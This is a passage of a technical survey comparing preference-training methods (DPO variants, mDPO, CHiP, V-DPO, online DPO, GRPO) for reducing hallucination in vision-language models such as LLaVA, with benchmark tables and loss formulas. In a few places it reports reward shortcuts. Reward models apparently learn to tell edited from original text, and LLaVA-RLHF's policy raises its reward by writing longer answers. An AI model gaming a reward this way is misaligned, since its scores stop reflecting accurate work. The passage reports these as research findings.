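| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% |

Each reward model scored below 50% on the other dataset, so it chose the wrong response more often than guessing would. In POVID the original text is preferred and the edited text is rejected, while in RLHF-V the edited text is preferred. The reward models may have learned to tell original text from edited text, as Amirloo and colleagues suggest, rather than to check the response against the image. A model trained with DPO could learn the same shortcut. Two unedited samples from one model don't differ in this way, which may partly explain why such pairs did well in both studies.

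### A retest of several methods

Yang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that DPO works well only when the training responses are on-policy, meaning that the model itself would be likely to write them. To support this, they retested released versions of earlier models under the same conditions. All the models in this table are based on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | AMBER, hallucination rate | AMBER, coverage | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
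|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 34.7% | 51.6% | 61% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4's correction, rephrased | Model's own, rephrased by GPT-4 | 35.6% | 52.1% | 65% |
| POVID | Answer from LLaVA's training data | Same answer with GPT-4V's errors | 34.3% | 51.3% | 60% |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own | Model's own | 16.2% | 50.4% | 38% |
| On-policy alignment DPO | GPT-4V's correction or a reference answer | Model's own | 11.6% | 47.9% | 45% |

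HA-DPO and POVID barely changed the hallucination rate, while RLAIF-V more than halved it with little loss of coverage. Yang and colleagues consider POVID's preferred responses on-policy because LLaVA had already trained on them. They argue that POVID's weakness is that GPT-4V invented the errors in its data, so training did not make LLaVA-1.5's own mistakes less likely.

The retest also includes LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on human rankings. Its rate of 46.6% was worse than LLaVA-1.5's, but this is weak evidence about the rankings because LLaVA-RLHF was built on an older LLaVA.

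On-policy alignment DPO is Yang and colleagues' own method. It tries to combine expert corrections with on-policy training in four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V receives each response with the image and a reference answer. It grades every sentence and corrects the errors with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected responses and the reference answers makes both more probable. This is the alignment step.
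4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model and also uses it as the reference model. The corrected responses and reference answers are preferred to the original responses. Extra terms in the loss stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely and encourage the model to use the image.

The reference answers are the preferred responses from RLAIF-V, so the method relies on that project's labelling as well as its own 4,800 corrections. GPT-4V also makes mistakes, and one example of its feedback in the paper's appendix contains hallucinations.

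Without the alignment step, the AMBER hallucination rate was 22.6% instead of 11.6%, while coverage was almost the same (48.0% and 47.9%). This is good evidence that the step helps, but the improvement may not come from making DPO more effective, because fine-tuning on better responses also reduces hallucination by itself. The next table separates the two effects.

| Base model | Alignment step | Before DPO | After DPO | Reduction from DPO |
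|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | 34.7% | 22.6% | 12.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 23.2% | 11.6% | 11.6 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | No | 31.8% | 27.5% | 4.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Yes | 21.4% | 12.8% | 8.6 points |

For the smaller model, DPO removed about the same number of points with or without the alignment step, so the gains from the two steps added up. For the larger model, DPO removed twice as many points with the alignment step as without it, as expected from Yang and colleagues' explanation.

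### Can a model learn from responses it would never write?

Yang and colleagues base their explanation on the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

If the reference model gives an expert's response a probability approaching zero while the policy gives it some fixed positive probability, the term for that response grows without limit, and so does the penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on this objective can never learn such a response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *P²-DPO* and call learning these responses "mathematically impossible".

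But the penalty is always finite, because a language model gives every response a positive probability. The model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities using softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive.

The penalty can still be large. In the earlier example, an expert's caption has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model. If training raises its probability to 1%, its term in the sum is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 200), or about 1.95, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.2. Since the policy would write this caption only once in a hundred responses, its reward would have to be about 19.5 higher than that of the model's usual captions to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the usual caption over it only about three times in a billion.

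DPO doesn't need such overwhelming evidence, because its loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. The practical obstacle, as described earlier, is that the weight on a pair shrinks once its margin is large, even if the preferred response is still very unlikely. *P²-DPO* again overstates the problem by treating the implicit reward of an off-policy response as infinite, which would make the weight zero. At the start of training, the weight is actually one half for every pair.

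There is also no clear line between on-policy and off-policy responses. Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above a small threshold, but the probability of a whole response shrinks with its length. A caption with a log-probability of −42, typical of the model's own captions in the earlier example, has a probability of less than one in a quintillion. The average log-probability per token is a better guide, and Yang and colleagues use it in their measurements.

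Those measurements used 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO without alignment hardly changed the probability of these responses, whereas the full method clearly raised it. This supports the view that DPO alone learns little from unlikely preferred responses. Its effect on hallucination may have come mostly from making the rejected responses less probable.

The KL penalty may be the cause, but this is less certain. The table gives the average divergence per token for the 7-billion-parameter model on the same responses.

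| Change measured | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Base model to DPO without alignment | 0.039 |
| Base model to fine-tuned model | 0.276 |
| Fine-tuned model to fine-tuned model after DPO | 0.025 |

DPO changed the model less after alignment, whereas one might expect it to change the model more if the penalty had been holding it back. There may have been less left to learn by then. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also explain the small changes. For DPO it started at a twentieth of the value used for fine-tuning.

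### Evidence for a weaker version of the claim

Other results suggest that responses become less useful as they become less likely under the model, without becoming useless. The strongest support comes from Lim and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of 5,200 pairs. In one, GPT-4V had corrected the responses, and in the other, LLaVA-1.5 had corrected its own with help from other models. GPT-4V's corrections lowered the AMBER hallucination rate only from 32.5% to 31.7%, while the model's own corrections lowered it to 12.6%. (The rate before training differs from the one Yang and colleagues measured.)

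The self-corrections may also have been more accurate than GPT-4V's, because detectors and two larger models had checked them and sent faulty ones back for another attempt. Coverage fell from 50.5% to 40.8% after training on the self-corrections, so part of the gain probably came from the model describing less. Lim and colleagues don't report coverage for the model trained on GPT-4V's corrections.

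GPT-4V's corrections worked better for Yang and colleagues than for Lim and colleagues, even without the alignment step. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V to change as little as possible, whereas Lim and colleagues asked it to add detail as well as make corrections, which probably moved the text further from what LLaVA-1.5 would generate. The amount of editing can't explain the whole difference, because Yang and colleagues also trained for four epochs instead of one and used the extra loss terms.

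Several other results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim:

- The human corrections in the RLHF-V dataset nearly halved LLaVA-1.5's rate on Object HalBench, although LLaVA-1.5 had written none of the responses.
- HSA-DPO's preferred responses are off-policy by Yang and colleagues' classification, because another model rewrites them. Yet in their comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, it has an AMBER hallucination rate of 13.4%, close to the 12.8% of their own method, and its coverage is only one point lower.
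- Amirloo and colleagues used preferred responses from either GPT-4V or LLaVA-1.5-7B to train LLaVA-1.6-7B, with GPT-4 adding the errors in both cases. The MMHalBench-V scores were 3.02 and 3.01. LLaVA-1.5's responses should be closer to what LLaVA-1.6 would write, but they gave no advantage on hallucination.
- Yu and colleagues used pairs of OmniLMM's responses to train four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Hallucination fell in all of them, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself.

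Pairs can therefore be reused across models, at least when the models make similar mistakes, as OmniLMM and LLaVA-1.5 seem to. Adding human corrections can also help. When Yu and colleagues combined the RLHF-V corrections with RLAIF-V's pairs, the model hallucinated less on Object HalBench than it did with the generated pairs alone.

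## How is preference training made to depend on the image?

Both responses in a preference pair describe the same image, so a model can sometimes learn which to prefer from the text alone. Suppose rejected captions of parks often mention a frisbee that isn't there. DPO can lower its loss by making "frisbee" less likely in every caption of a park, even when the image shows one. The model would hallucinate fewer frisbees without learning to check the image.

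### Training with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench.

This striking result comes from only one small model and 96 questions. DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that could be due to the images. VLFeedback's responses also come from twelve models, and a policy can learn to tell their styles apart without using the images. This should be harder with pairs that differ only in a corrected phrase.

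Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, measured how much more probable the accurate response was than the hallucinated one, both with the image and with zeros in its place. DPO widened the gap in log-probability by 7.58 even without the image. At least part of what the model learned was therefore a preference for certain text.

### Comparing an intact image with a damaged one

mDPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a comparison in which the text stays the same and only the image changes. Write $m$ for the image, $x$ for the prompt and $\hat r(m,y)$ for the implicit reward of response $y$ given that image. With $m_w$ as the original image and $m_l$ as a damaged copy, the new term is

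$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,y_w)\big)$$

The damaged copy is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. A crop of the park photograph might show only some grass and part of the umbrella. The loss falls when "A man sits on a bench beside his dog" gains more probability with the full photograph than with the crop. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, the model can't lower the loss by favoring the sentence's style.

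mDPO also adds an anchor to counter likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

By default, $\delta$ is 0, and the full loss is the sum of the DPO loss and these two terms. In the earlier example, run B had the lower DPO loss (0.40, against 0.44 for run A) although its preferred response had become much less likely. The anchor adds 0.60 to the loss of run A and 0.85 to that of run B, so run A now has the lower total. The anchor penalizes negative rewards but doesn't guarantee a positive one.

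The table shows what each term contributed for Bunny.

| Training loss | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three terms | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison improved results more than the anchor did, and using both improved them by more than the sum of their separate effects. A likely reason is that the image comparison's loss, like DPO's, depends only on a gap, in this case between how likely the caption is with one image and with the other. The loss can therefore fall while the caption becomes less likely with both images, which the anchor discourages.

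Questions with a false premise, one of the eight question types in MMHal-Bench, accounted for about half of the improvement over DPO in the overall score. The average score on these twelve questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This fits the method's purpose, since a model has to use the image to reject a false premise. But the model also described less of the images, with coverage on AMBER of 67.4%, compared with 74.1% after DPO.

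### Which damaged image to use

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) used the same image comparison and also tested other ways of damaging the image. The base model was LLaVA-1.6-7B, and the preference pairs were the human corrections in the RLHF-V dataset. The table gives the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench in both studies. The two columns are not comparable because the models and data differ.

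| Damaged image | mDPO | CHiP |
|---|---|---|
| None (no image comparison) | 40.3% | 9.2% |
| Unrelated image | 40.7% | 10.9% |
| All black | Not tested | 9.4% |
| Rotated | Not tested | 7.8% |
| Crop of 20% to 50% | 33.7% | Not tested |
| Small or random crop | 27.0% | 5.8% |
| Noise | Not tested | 4.9% |

Using an unrelated or black image was no better than leaving the comparison out. Such images are so different from the original that the model can tell them apart without checking whether the caption is true. CHiP adds a medium amount of noise, 500 steps of the process that image generators use to turn a picture into static. With fewer steps the two images were too similar, and with more they were too easy to distinguish.

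### Adding finer comparisons of the text

CHiP combines the image comparison with three losses on the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + \lambda_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The segment loss is DPO with extra weight on the phrases that differ between the two responses, much as in RLHF-V. The token loss compares the policy with the reference model at every position in a response:

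$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \text{sg}\big[\beta D(y_w)\big] - \beta D(y_l), \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|m,x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot|m,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The symbol sg means no gradient passes through that part. As printed in the paper, the token loss therefore acts only on the rejected response, where it pushes the policy away from the reference model.

| Training loss | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
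|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.0% | 43.8% |
| DPO, image | 9.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO, segment, token | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| DPO, image, token | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| DPO, image, segment | 6.1% | 40.8% |
| All four | 4.9% | 39.6% |

By itself, the image comparison helped much less than it did in mDPO, lowering the rate from 11.0% to 9.8%, or by about four responses out of 300. One possible reason is that human-corrected pairs share most of their wording, so DPO already had fewer stylistic shortcuts. Yet removing the image comparison from the full loss nearly doubled the rate, from 4.9% to 9.2%. The image comparison seems to work best when the text losses already emphasize the phrases that matter. On MMHal-Bench, the best and worst results differ by only about four questions.

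An image term can also affect whether the output is usable. On-policy alignment DPO, which fine-tunes on corrected responses before DPO, includes such a term, and removing it raised the share of outputs that repeated endlessly from 0.6% to 15.7%. A benchmark that only counts hallucinated objects could miss much of that damage.

### Rewarding reliance on the image

V-DPO changes the objective itself. It adds a reward for giving different predictions with the image than without it:

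$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(m,x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|m,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|m,x)\,\|\,\pi(y|x)\big)$$

Let $G(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|m,x) - \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which measures how much the image raises the log-probability of a response. The implicit reward then becomes

$$\hat r_V(y) = \beta\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,x)} - (1-\gamma)\,G(y)\Big], \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

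Xie and colleagues let no gradient pass through $G$, so subtracting it changes only the weight on each pair. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and a pair has reached a margin of 3 under DPO, where its weight is 0.05. If the image supports the preferred response by 20 more than it supports the rejected one, and $\gamma$ is 0, the margin drops to 1 and the weight rises to 0.27. Training therefore continues for longer on pairs whose order depends on the image than on pairs that the model can order equally well from the text.

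V-DPO also uses image-contrast pairs, each with one response and two images. ChatGPT suggests an unusual replacement for an object, an image generator paints it in, and CLIP checks that the result matches the suggestion. For example, a penguin might replace the dog in the park, so that a caption naming either animal fits only one of the images. These edits are more precise than a crop because most of the scene stays the same.

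The gains over DPO were larger with this synthetic data than with human corrections. With 5,000 synthetic pairs, the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMHal-Bench was 53%, compared with 59% for DPO. With the human-corrected RLHF-V pairs, it was 56%, compared with 60% for DPO.

### Rewarding individual words

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, apply a similar idea to each token. They add noise to the image and measure how much the model's raw score for the token drops:

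$$s_i = \text{score}(y_i \mid m, x, y_{<i}) - \text{score}(y_i \mid m_{\text{noisy}}, x, y_{<i})$$

"Dog" should have a high $s_i$ because the model needs the image to choose it, while "beside" should have a lower one. A token in the preferred response gets the factor $c_i = 0.5 + \sigma(s_i)$, and a token in the rejected response gets $c_i = 1.5 - \sigma(s_i)$. The reward for a response is

$$r'(y) = \beta \sum_i \Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)} + \log \frac{c_i^{\theta}}{c_i^{\text{ref}}}\Big]$$

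where each probability is conditional on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. The factor is always between 0.5 and 1.5, so the extra part can add or subtract at most log 3, about 1.1, per token before multiplication by $\beta$. Its design encourages $s_i$ to rise in both responses.

On the RLHF-V pairs, this lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench to 51.0%, compared with 58.3% for DPO, a difference of seven questions. Applying the factors only to preferred responses gave 56.3%, and only to rejected ones gave 53.1%. When Gu and colleagues reversed the factors, the rate was 64.6%, higher than before any preference training.

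Two results make it less certain that the method works by picking out visual words. First, it still clearly beat DPO with zero noise steps. Gu and colleagues attribute this to small losses of information when their code converts the image to numbers and back, but those losses should reveal little about which words depend on the image. Second, on the reference answers to MMHal-Bench, training raised the average $s_i$ by 3.9 for nouns and adjectives and by 4.0 for all other words, so the model also became more sensitive to noise on words that describe nothing in the picture.

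### Words the model cannot yet connect to the image

V-DPO and token preference optimisation both rely on the model's own sensitivity to the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that this sensitivity is a poor guide to what matters while the model is still in training. The model reacts strongly to things it already recognises, so methods based on sensitivity give those things more weight. In their example, the model is sensitive to the men in a picture but not to the ships, so it gets little training on the ships.

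Their method, UE-DPO, blurs the image with noise and finds the token $\hat a$ that the model would then consider most likely. It compares this guess with the actual next token $a$ while the model sees the clear image:

$$u = \text{score}(\hat a \mid \text{clear image}) - \text{score}(a \mid \text{clear image})$$

Suppose the next word in the preferred caption is "umbrella", but the model would guess "tree" from a blurred photograph. If it still scores "tree" higher than "umbrella" with the clear photograph, $u$ is positive and the model has probably failed to use what the image shows.

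For LLaVA-1.5-7B, UE-DPO adds up to 30% more weight to the 40% of tokens in preferred responses that are least sensitive to blurring the image. In rejected responses, it reduces the penalty by up to 30% for the 40% of tokens that are most sensitive, which protects accurate visual details.

The increase for preferred responses provided nearly all of the benefit. On the RLHF-V pairs, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 60% with DPO, 50% with the increase alone, 55% with the reduced penalty alone and 48% with both. Some of the improvement may come from stronger training overall. The new weights multiply the policy's log-probabilities but not the reference model's, so the margin starts below zero and the pair's gradient weight starts above one half.

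The method could also worsen one cause of hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, it puts extra weight on "other people", tiny figures in the background. If the image encoder cannot represent them, more pressure to mention them teaches the model to guess. Sun and colleagues made a similar argument about imitation.

### Pairs that are too easy

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, attribute the problem to the mix of easy and hard training pairs. When they tracked rewards on held-out pairs, the margin grew much faster for easy pairs than for hard ones. They argue that DPO overfits to obvious differences and learns too little from subtle ones.

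DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is before training. CLIP measures how much better the preferred response matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable the preferred response is. The method converts each difference into a score between 0 and 1, then averages the two scores, giving more weight to the model that more often scores the preferred response higher. It adds 1 to this average and multiplies $\beta$ by the result. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.2, the value stays near 0.2 for the hardest pairs and rises to nearly 0.4 for the easiest.

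In DA-DPO, a higher $\beta$ lets the model learn easy pairs quickly, then reduces their influence. A pair's influence is $\beta$ times its weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin divided by $\beta$. At the start $\Delta$ is 0, so the easiest pairs have twice the influence of the hardest ones. Once $\Delta$ exceeds about 4.4, the easiest pairs have less influence than the hardest, and at a $\Delta$ of 10 they have less than a third as much.

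The evidence that easy pairs are harmful is mixed. Qiu and colleagues split the training data into quarters by difficulty and ran plain DPO on each. With difficulty estimated by CLIP, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 41.3% for the hardest quarter and 52.7% for the easiest. With LLaVA's estimates, the rates were 46.7% and 46.3%. Removing the easiest 25% of pairs lowered plain DPO's rate from 43.3% to 38.3%, close to DA-DPO's 37.7% in the same comparison, though DA-DPO did better on most other benchmarks.

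DA-DPO also raises the average $\beta$ from 0.2 to about 0.3. A run of plain DPO at 0.3 would show how much of the gain comes from treating pairs differently.

### Negative images that are too weak

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of random crops. A crop may still contain some of what the caption describes, so the loss can penalise a statement that is true of the crop. It may also cut out the scene that leads the model to guess, as when a crop shows only a patch of grass and gives the model little reason to mention a bench.

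HII-DPO instead hides one object and leaves the rest of the scene:

1. The detector Grounding DINO finds objects from the 80 COCO categories.
2. The program masks one kind of object repeatedly, until the detector no longer finds it.
3. The model in training writes ten descriptions of the masked image. The method keeps the image only if at least five mention the missing object.
4. The model writes alternative next sentences after the same opening. A sentence that mentions an object the detector cannot find becomes the rejected one, and an accurate sentence becomes the preferred one.

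In the park image, the program might mask the bench. The rejected sentence would then be "The man is sitting on a bench", and the preferred one might describe the dog. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss with the masked image as input. Yang and colleagues report that their method reduces hallucination by up to 92% compared with the base models. That figure also includes the effects of using the model's own sentences and shared openings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the masked images.

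### Details the model looks at but gets wrong

P²-DPO trains a model on two kinds of preference pairs, both written by the model itself. The first kind addresses what Zhang and colleagues call a perceptual bottleneck, where the model attends to the right part of an image but still describes it wrongly. The method finds the region that receives the most attention. The model then writes the preferred response from the original image together with an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected response from an image with the region partly erased. The second kind addresses hallucinations that even slight noise in an image can cause. The model writes the preferred response from the clean image using contrastive decoding, and the rejected response from a noisy image.

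Erasing a region resembles bias-driven sampling, which masks almost the whole image, but it removes only the part the question is about. The method discards pairs if the text is unnatural or if the probabilities differ by too much or too little. Neither filter checks the preferred response against the image, so if a closer view misleads the model, the label could be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that text corrections barely train the visual side of a model. They say both responses in a corrected pair depend on the image to a similar degree, so the gradients for the visual parameters largely cancel. They acknowledge that this argument is partly heuristic, but they overlook that the gradients need not cancel if the two captions depend on different parts of the image, even if they depend on it equally.

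### Gains over plain DPO on the same data

The next table compares each method with DPO on the same pairs, using the AMBER hallucination rate. The base model is LLaVA-1.5-7B for every method except CHiP, which uses LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Method | Training pairs | Hallucination rate, DPO → method | Coverage, DPO → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | VLFeedback (10,000) | 34.5% → 24.5% | 55.1% → 52.4% |
| DA-DPO | VLFeedback (10,000) | 34.5% → 29.7% | 55.1% → 53.0% |
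| DA-DPO | Human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF | 33.7% → 27.6% | 50.8% → 50.7% |
| V-DPO | Synthetic, with edited images | 33.6% → 30.8% | 50.2% → 49.1% |
| V-DPO | RLHF-V | 27.3% → 27.3% | 49.7% → 49.7% |
| CHiP | RLHF-V | 38.9% → 24.5% | 61.0% → 57.8% |
| UE-DPO | RLHF-V | 22.9% → 17.4% | Not reported |
| UE-DPO | RLAIF-V | 13.4% → 12.5% | Not reported |

Most of the new losses reduce hallucination, and the largest reductions come from methods that compare two images. Some of the reduction is probably due to the models describing less, since coverage usually fell too. DA-DPO's result on human rankings is the clearest exception.

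The preference pairs matter at least as much as the loss. In the UE-DPO paper, switching plain DPO from the RLHF-V pairs to the RLAIF-V pairs, a set about three times as large, lowered the hallucination rate by 9.5 points. UE-DPO's new weights lowered it by less than that on either dataset, and by less than a point on the RLAIF-V pairs, which suggests that an elaborate loss helps most when the data is poorly matched to the model.

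Training settings also have a sizeable effect. Plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the RLHF-V pairs gave a rate of 27.3% in Xie and colleagues' experiments and 22.9% in the UE-DPO paper. The 4.4-point difference is as large as some of the gains in the table.

### What the extra terms cost

Plain DPO runs the policy twice for each preference pair, once per response. The counts below come from the loss formulas and exclude runs of the reference model.

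| Method | Extra images | Policy runs per pair | Main new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | One crop | 3 | Crop size, anchor |
| CHiP | One noisy copy | 3 | Amount of noise, two loss weights, emphasis on changed phrases |
| V-DPO | None, or one edited image | Up to 4 | Strength of guidance |
| Token preference optimisation | One noisy copy | 4 | Amount of noise, base value of the factor |
| UE-DPO | One noisy copy | 4 | Amount of noise, strength, share of tokens |
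| DA-DPO | None | 2 | Choice of scoring models |
| HII-DPO | Masked image replaces the original | 2 | Detection threshold, number of descriptions |
| P²-DPO | One enlarged, one erased, one noisy | 2, plus a calibration loss | Filters for text quality and probability |

Two of the four runs in V-DPO and UE-DPO need no gradient, so they take much less computation than the other two. DA-DPO, HII-DPO and P²-DPO do most of their additional work before training. HII-DPO, for instance, needs ten descriptions of every masked image, including those it discards. Some methods also make it harder to compute the reference model's probabilities in advance, as DPO allows. CHiP's token loss needs these probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, and storing them would take a great deal of space.

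Even so, training requires only modest compute. CHiP trained LLaVA-1.6-7B in about three hours on four H100 GPUs. Tuning is the greater burden because the best settings depend on the model and the data. CHiP sets its segment weight to 3 for LLaVA-1.6 and 1 for Muffin. V-DPO sets $\gamma$ to 0 for human corrections and 0.75 for synthetic pairs, where a $\gamma$ of 0 made hallucination worse.

Tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Fu and colleagues chose CHiP's segment weight based on its results on AMBER, then used AMBER as one of the benchmarks for comparing CHiP with DPO. This probably matters little for UE-DPO, because its AMBER rate ranged from 17.4% to 19.2% across the five strengths tested, well below plain DPO's 22.9%.

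## Is online reinforcement learning worth its extra cost?

Online methods sample new responses from the model throughout training, so their data doesn't go out of date as DPO's fixed pairs do. However, they use much more compute to generate text, and they need a way to score each response. So far they have mainly made answers more detailed, and they have not consistently reduced hallucination more than DPO. The best results, from late 2026, come from methods that score separate parts of a response, while simpler online methods sometimes did worse than DPO.

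### PPO, online DPO and mixed DPO on one model

Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on the images and prompts from POVID with several algorithms, including PPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO needs no value model. In this study, it sampled four responses to each prompt and compared the reward of each with the average reward of the other three.

Both algorithms failed when the reward model was trained on POVID's pairs, because the policy's responses collapsed during training. That reward model may have learned to recognise GPT-4V's edits, which would be of little use for scoring the policy's unedited responses. Training was stable with a reward model trained on the much larger VLFeedback dataset.

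The judge for online DPO was again LLaVA-1.6-34B, which is nearly five times the size of the policy. Mixed DPO uses a stored pair half the time and a newly sampled pair otherwise.

| Training | MMHalBench-V | Helpfulness | POPE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.85 | 86.4 | 68.1% |
| DPO | 3.07 | 78.63 | 88.1 | 73.5% |
| PPO | 3.09 | 80.17 | 87.5 | 67.2% |
| RLOO | 2.72 | 78.72 | 87.2 | 64.6% |
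| Online DPO | 2.94 | 82.61 | 86.5 | 68.5% |
| Mixed DPO | 3.10 | 82.75 | 88.0 | 74.5% |

PPO did no better than DPO on hallucination, although its reward model was trained on far more data. The runs with the highest reward also did no better on the benchmarks than runs that stayed closer to the reference model. LLaVA-RLHF's policy similarly raised its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

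Online DPO improved helpfulness but reduced hallucination less than ordinary DPO did. This makes sense because GPT-4V wrote POVID's rejected responses to contain hallucinations, whereas two fresh samples may differ mostly in other ways. Mixed DPO kept both benefits. Its 0.03 lead over DPO on MMHalBench-V is too small to be meaningful, but its four-point lead in helpfulness is larger than the two-point difference between the paper's own measurements of the untrained model.

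Online DPO's results also depend on the quality of the judge. When LLaVA-1.6-7B replaced the 34-billion-parameter model as judge, online DPO scored only 2.72 on MMHalBench-V, no better than the untrained model. So although online DPO avoids training a reward model, it may need a large judge running throughout training.

### Making pairs from the model's current errors

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, combine online DPO with the image comparisons described in the previous section. Their method repeats these steps during training:

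1. The model writes 16 responses to an image and a question.
2. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, compares each response with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 10.
3. A program pairs responses whose scores differ by more than 3 points, with the preferred one above 5 and the rejected one below 5. If every response is poor, the reference answer can serve as the preferred one.
4. Qwen2.5-7B describes an image that would fit the rejected response, and an image generator draws it. If the rejected response put a frisbee in the park, the new image might show one.
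5. The model trains on the two responses with DPO, and on the preferred response with the original and generated images.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the sum of the changes in accuracy on four general benchmarks. GRPO, explained below, made two passes through the training data, and OViP made one.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER coverage | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | General accuracy |
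|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 50.0% | 1.90 | 57.2 | |
| DPO | 26.6% | 48.9% | 2.35 | 56.7 | −3.9 |
| mDPO | 25.5% | 48.6% | 2.55 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
| GRPO | 35.0% | 51.2% | 2.45 | 58.7 | −3.8 |
| OViP | 33.2% | 51.1% | 2.52 | 63.1 | +0.9 |

OViP hallucinated objects more often than offline DPO but described more of each image, and it was the only method in the table that didn't lose general accuracy. Its lead over DPO on MMHalBench-V may be noise. OViP's image loss includes a term for the response with no image, but at the paper's settings this term cancels out, which makes the loss identical to a simpler one. A test of the two losses gave scores of 2.35 and 2.17. If that test used those settings, the difference was due to chance, and it was as large as OViP's lead.

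Liu and colleagues also compared online and offline training directly. The offline version used pairs sampled from the same model before training began, so both versions learned from the model's own responses. Online training did better on every benchmark, with both plain DPO and the OViP loss. On a combined index where the untrained model scores 0 and two passes of OViP score 10, its advantage was at least 4 points. This is the clearest evidence that keeping the pairs up to date helps, at least for this model.

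Training OViP took about 17 hours on seven A800 chips, a variant of the A100, or 119 chip-hours. Four chips trained the model, one ran the judge and two generated images. This is about 15 times the computing used to train RLHF-V, but less than a third of what RLAIF-V used to make its pairs and train over four rounds. The comparison somewhat favours OViP, because its training data comes from RLAIF-V and so benefits from that project's labelling. The image generator may not be worth the computing it uses, since replacing its images with random crops lowered the combined index only from 10.9 to 9.8.

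### How group relative policy optimisation works

Many newer studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. Like RLOO, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards, so it needs no value model. According to *Vision-G1* (2025), GRPO works well for problems whose answers a program can check. The program computes the reward by comparing the response with a known answer or a list of objects, so no reward model is needed.

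The advantage of response $i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Suppose the model writes four captions of the invented park photograph, and the reward is the share of mentioned objects that are in the photograph. The mean reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.166.

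| Caption | Wrong objects | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man sits on a bench beside his dog. | 0 of 3 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| A man sits on a bench beside his dog, with a blue bicycle behind him. | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| A man sits on a bench beside his dog, with a red bicycle behind him and a frisbee on the grass. | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | −0.30 |
| A man sits on a bench beside his dog, with a cat and a frisbee on the grass. | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | −1.51 |

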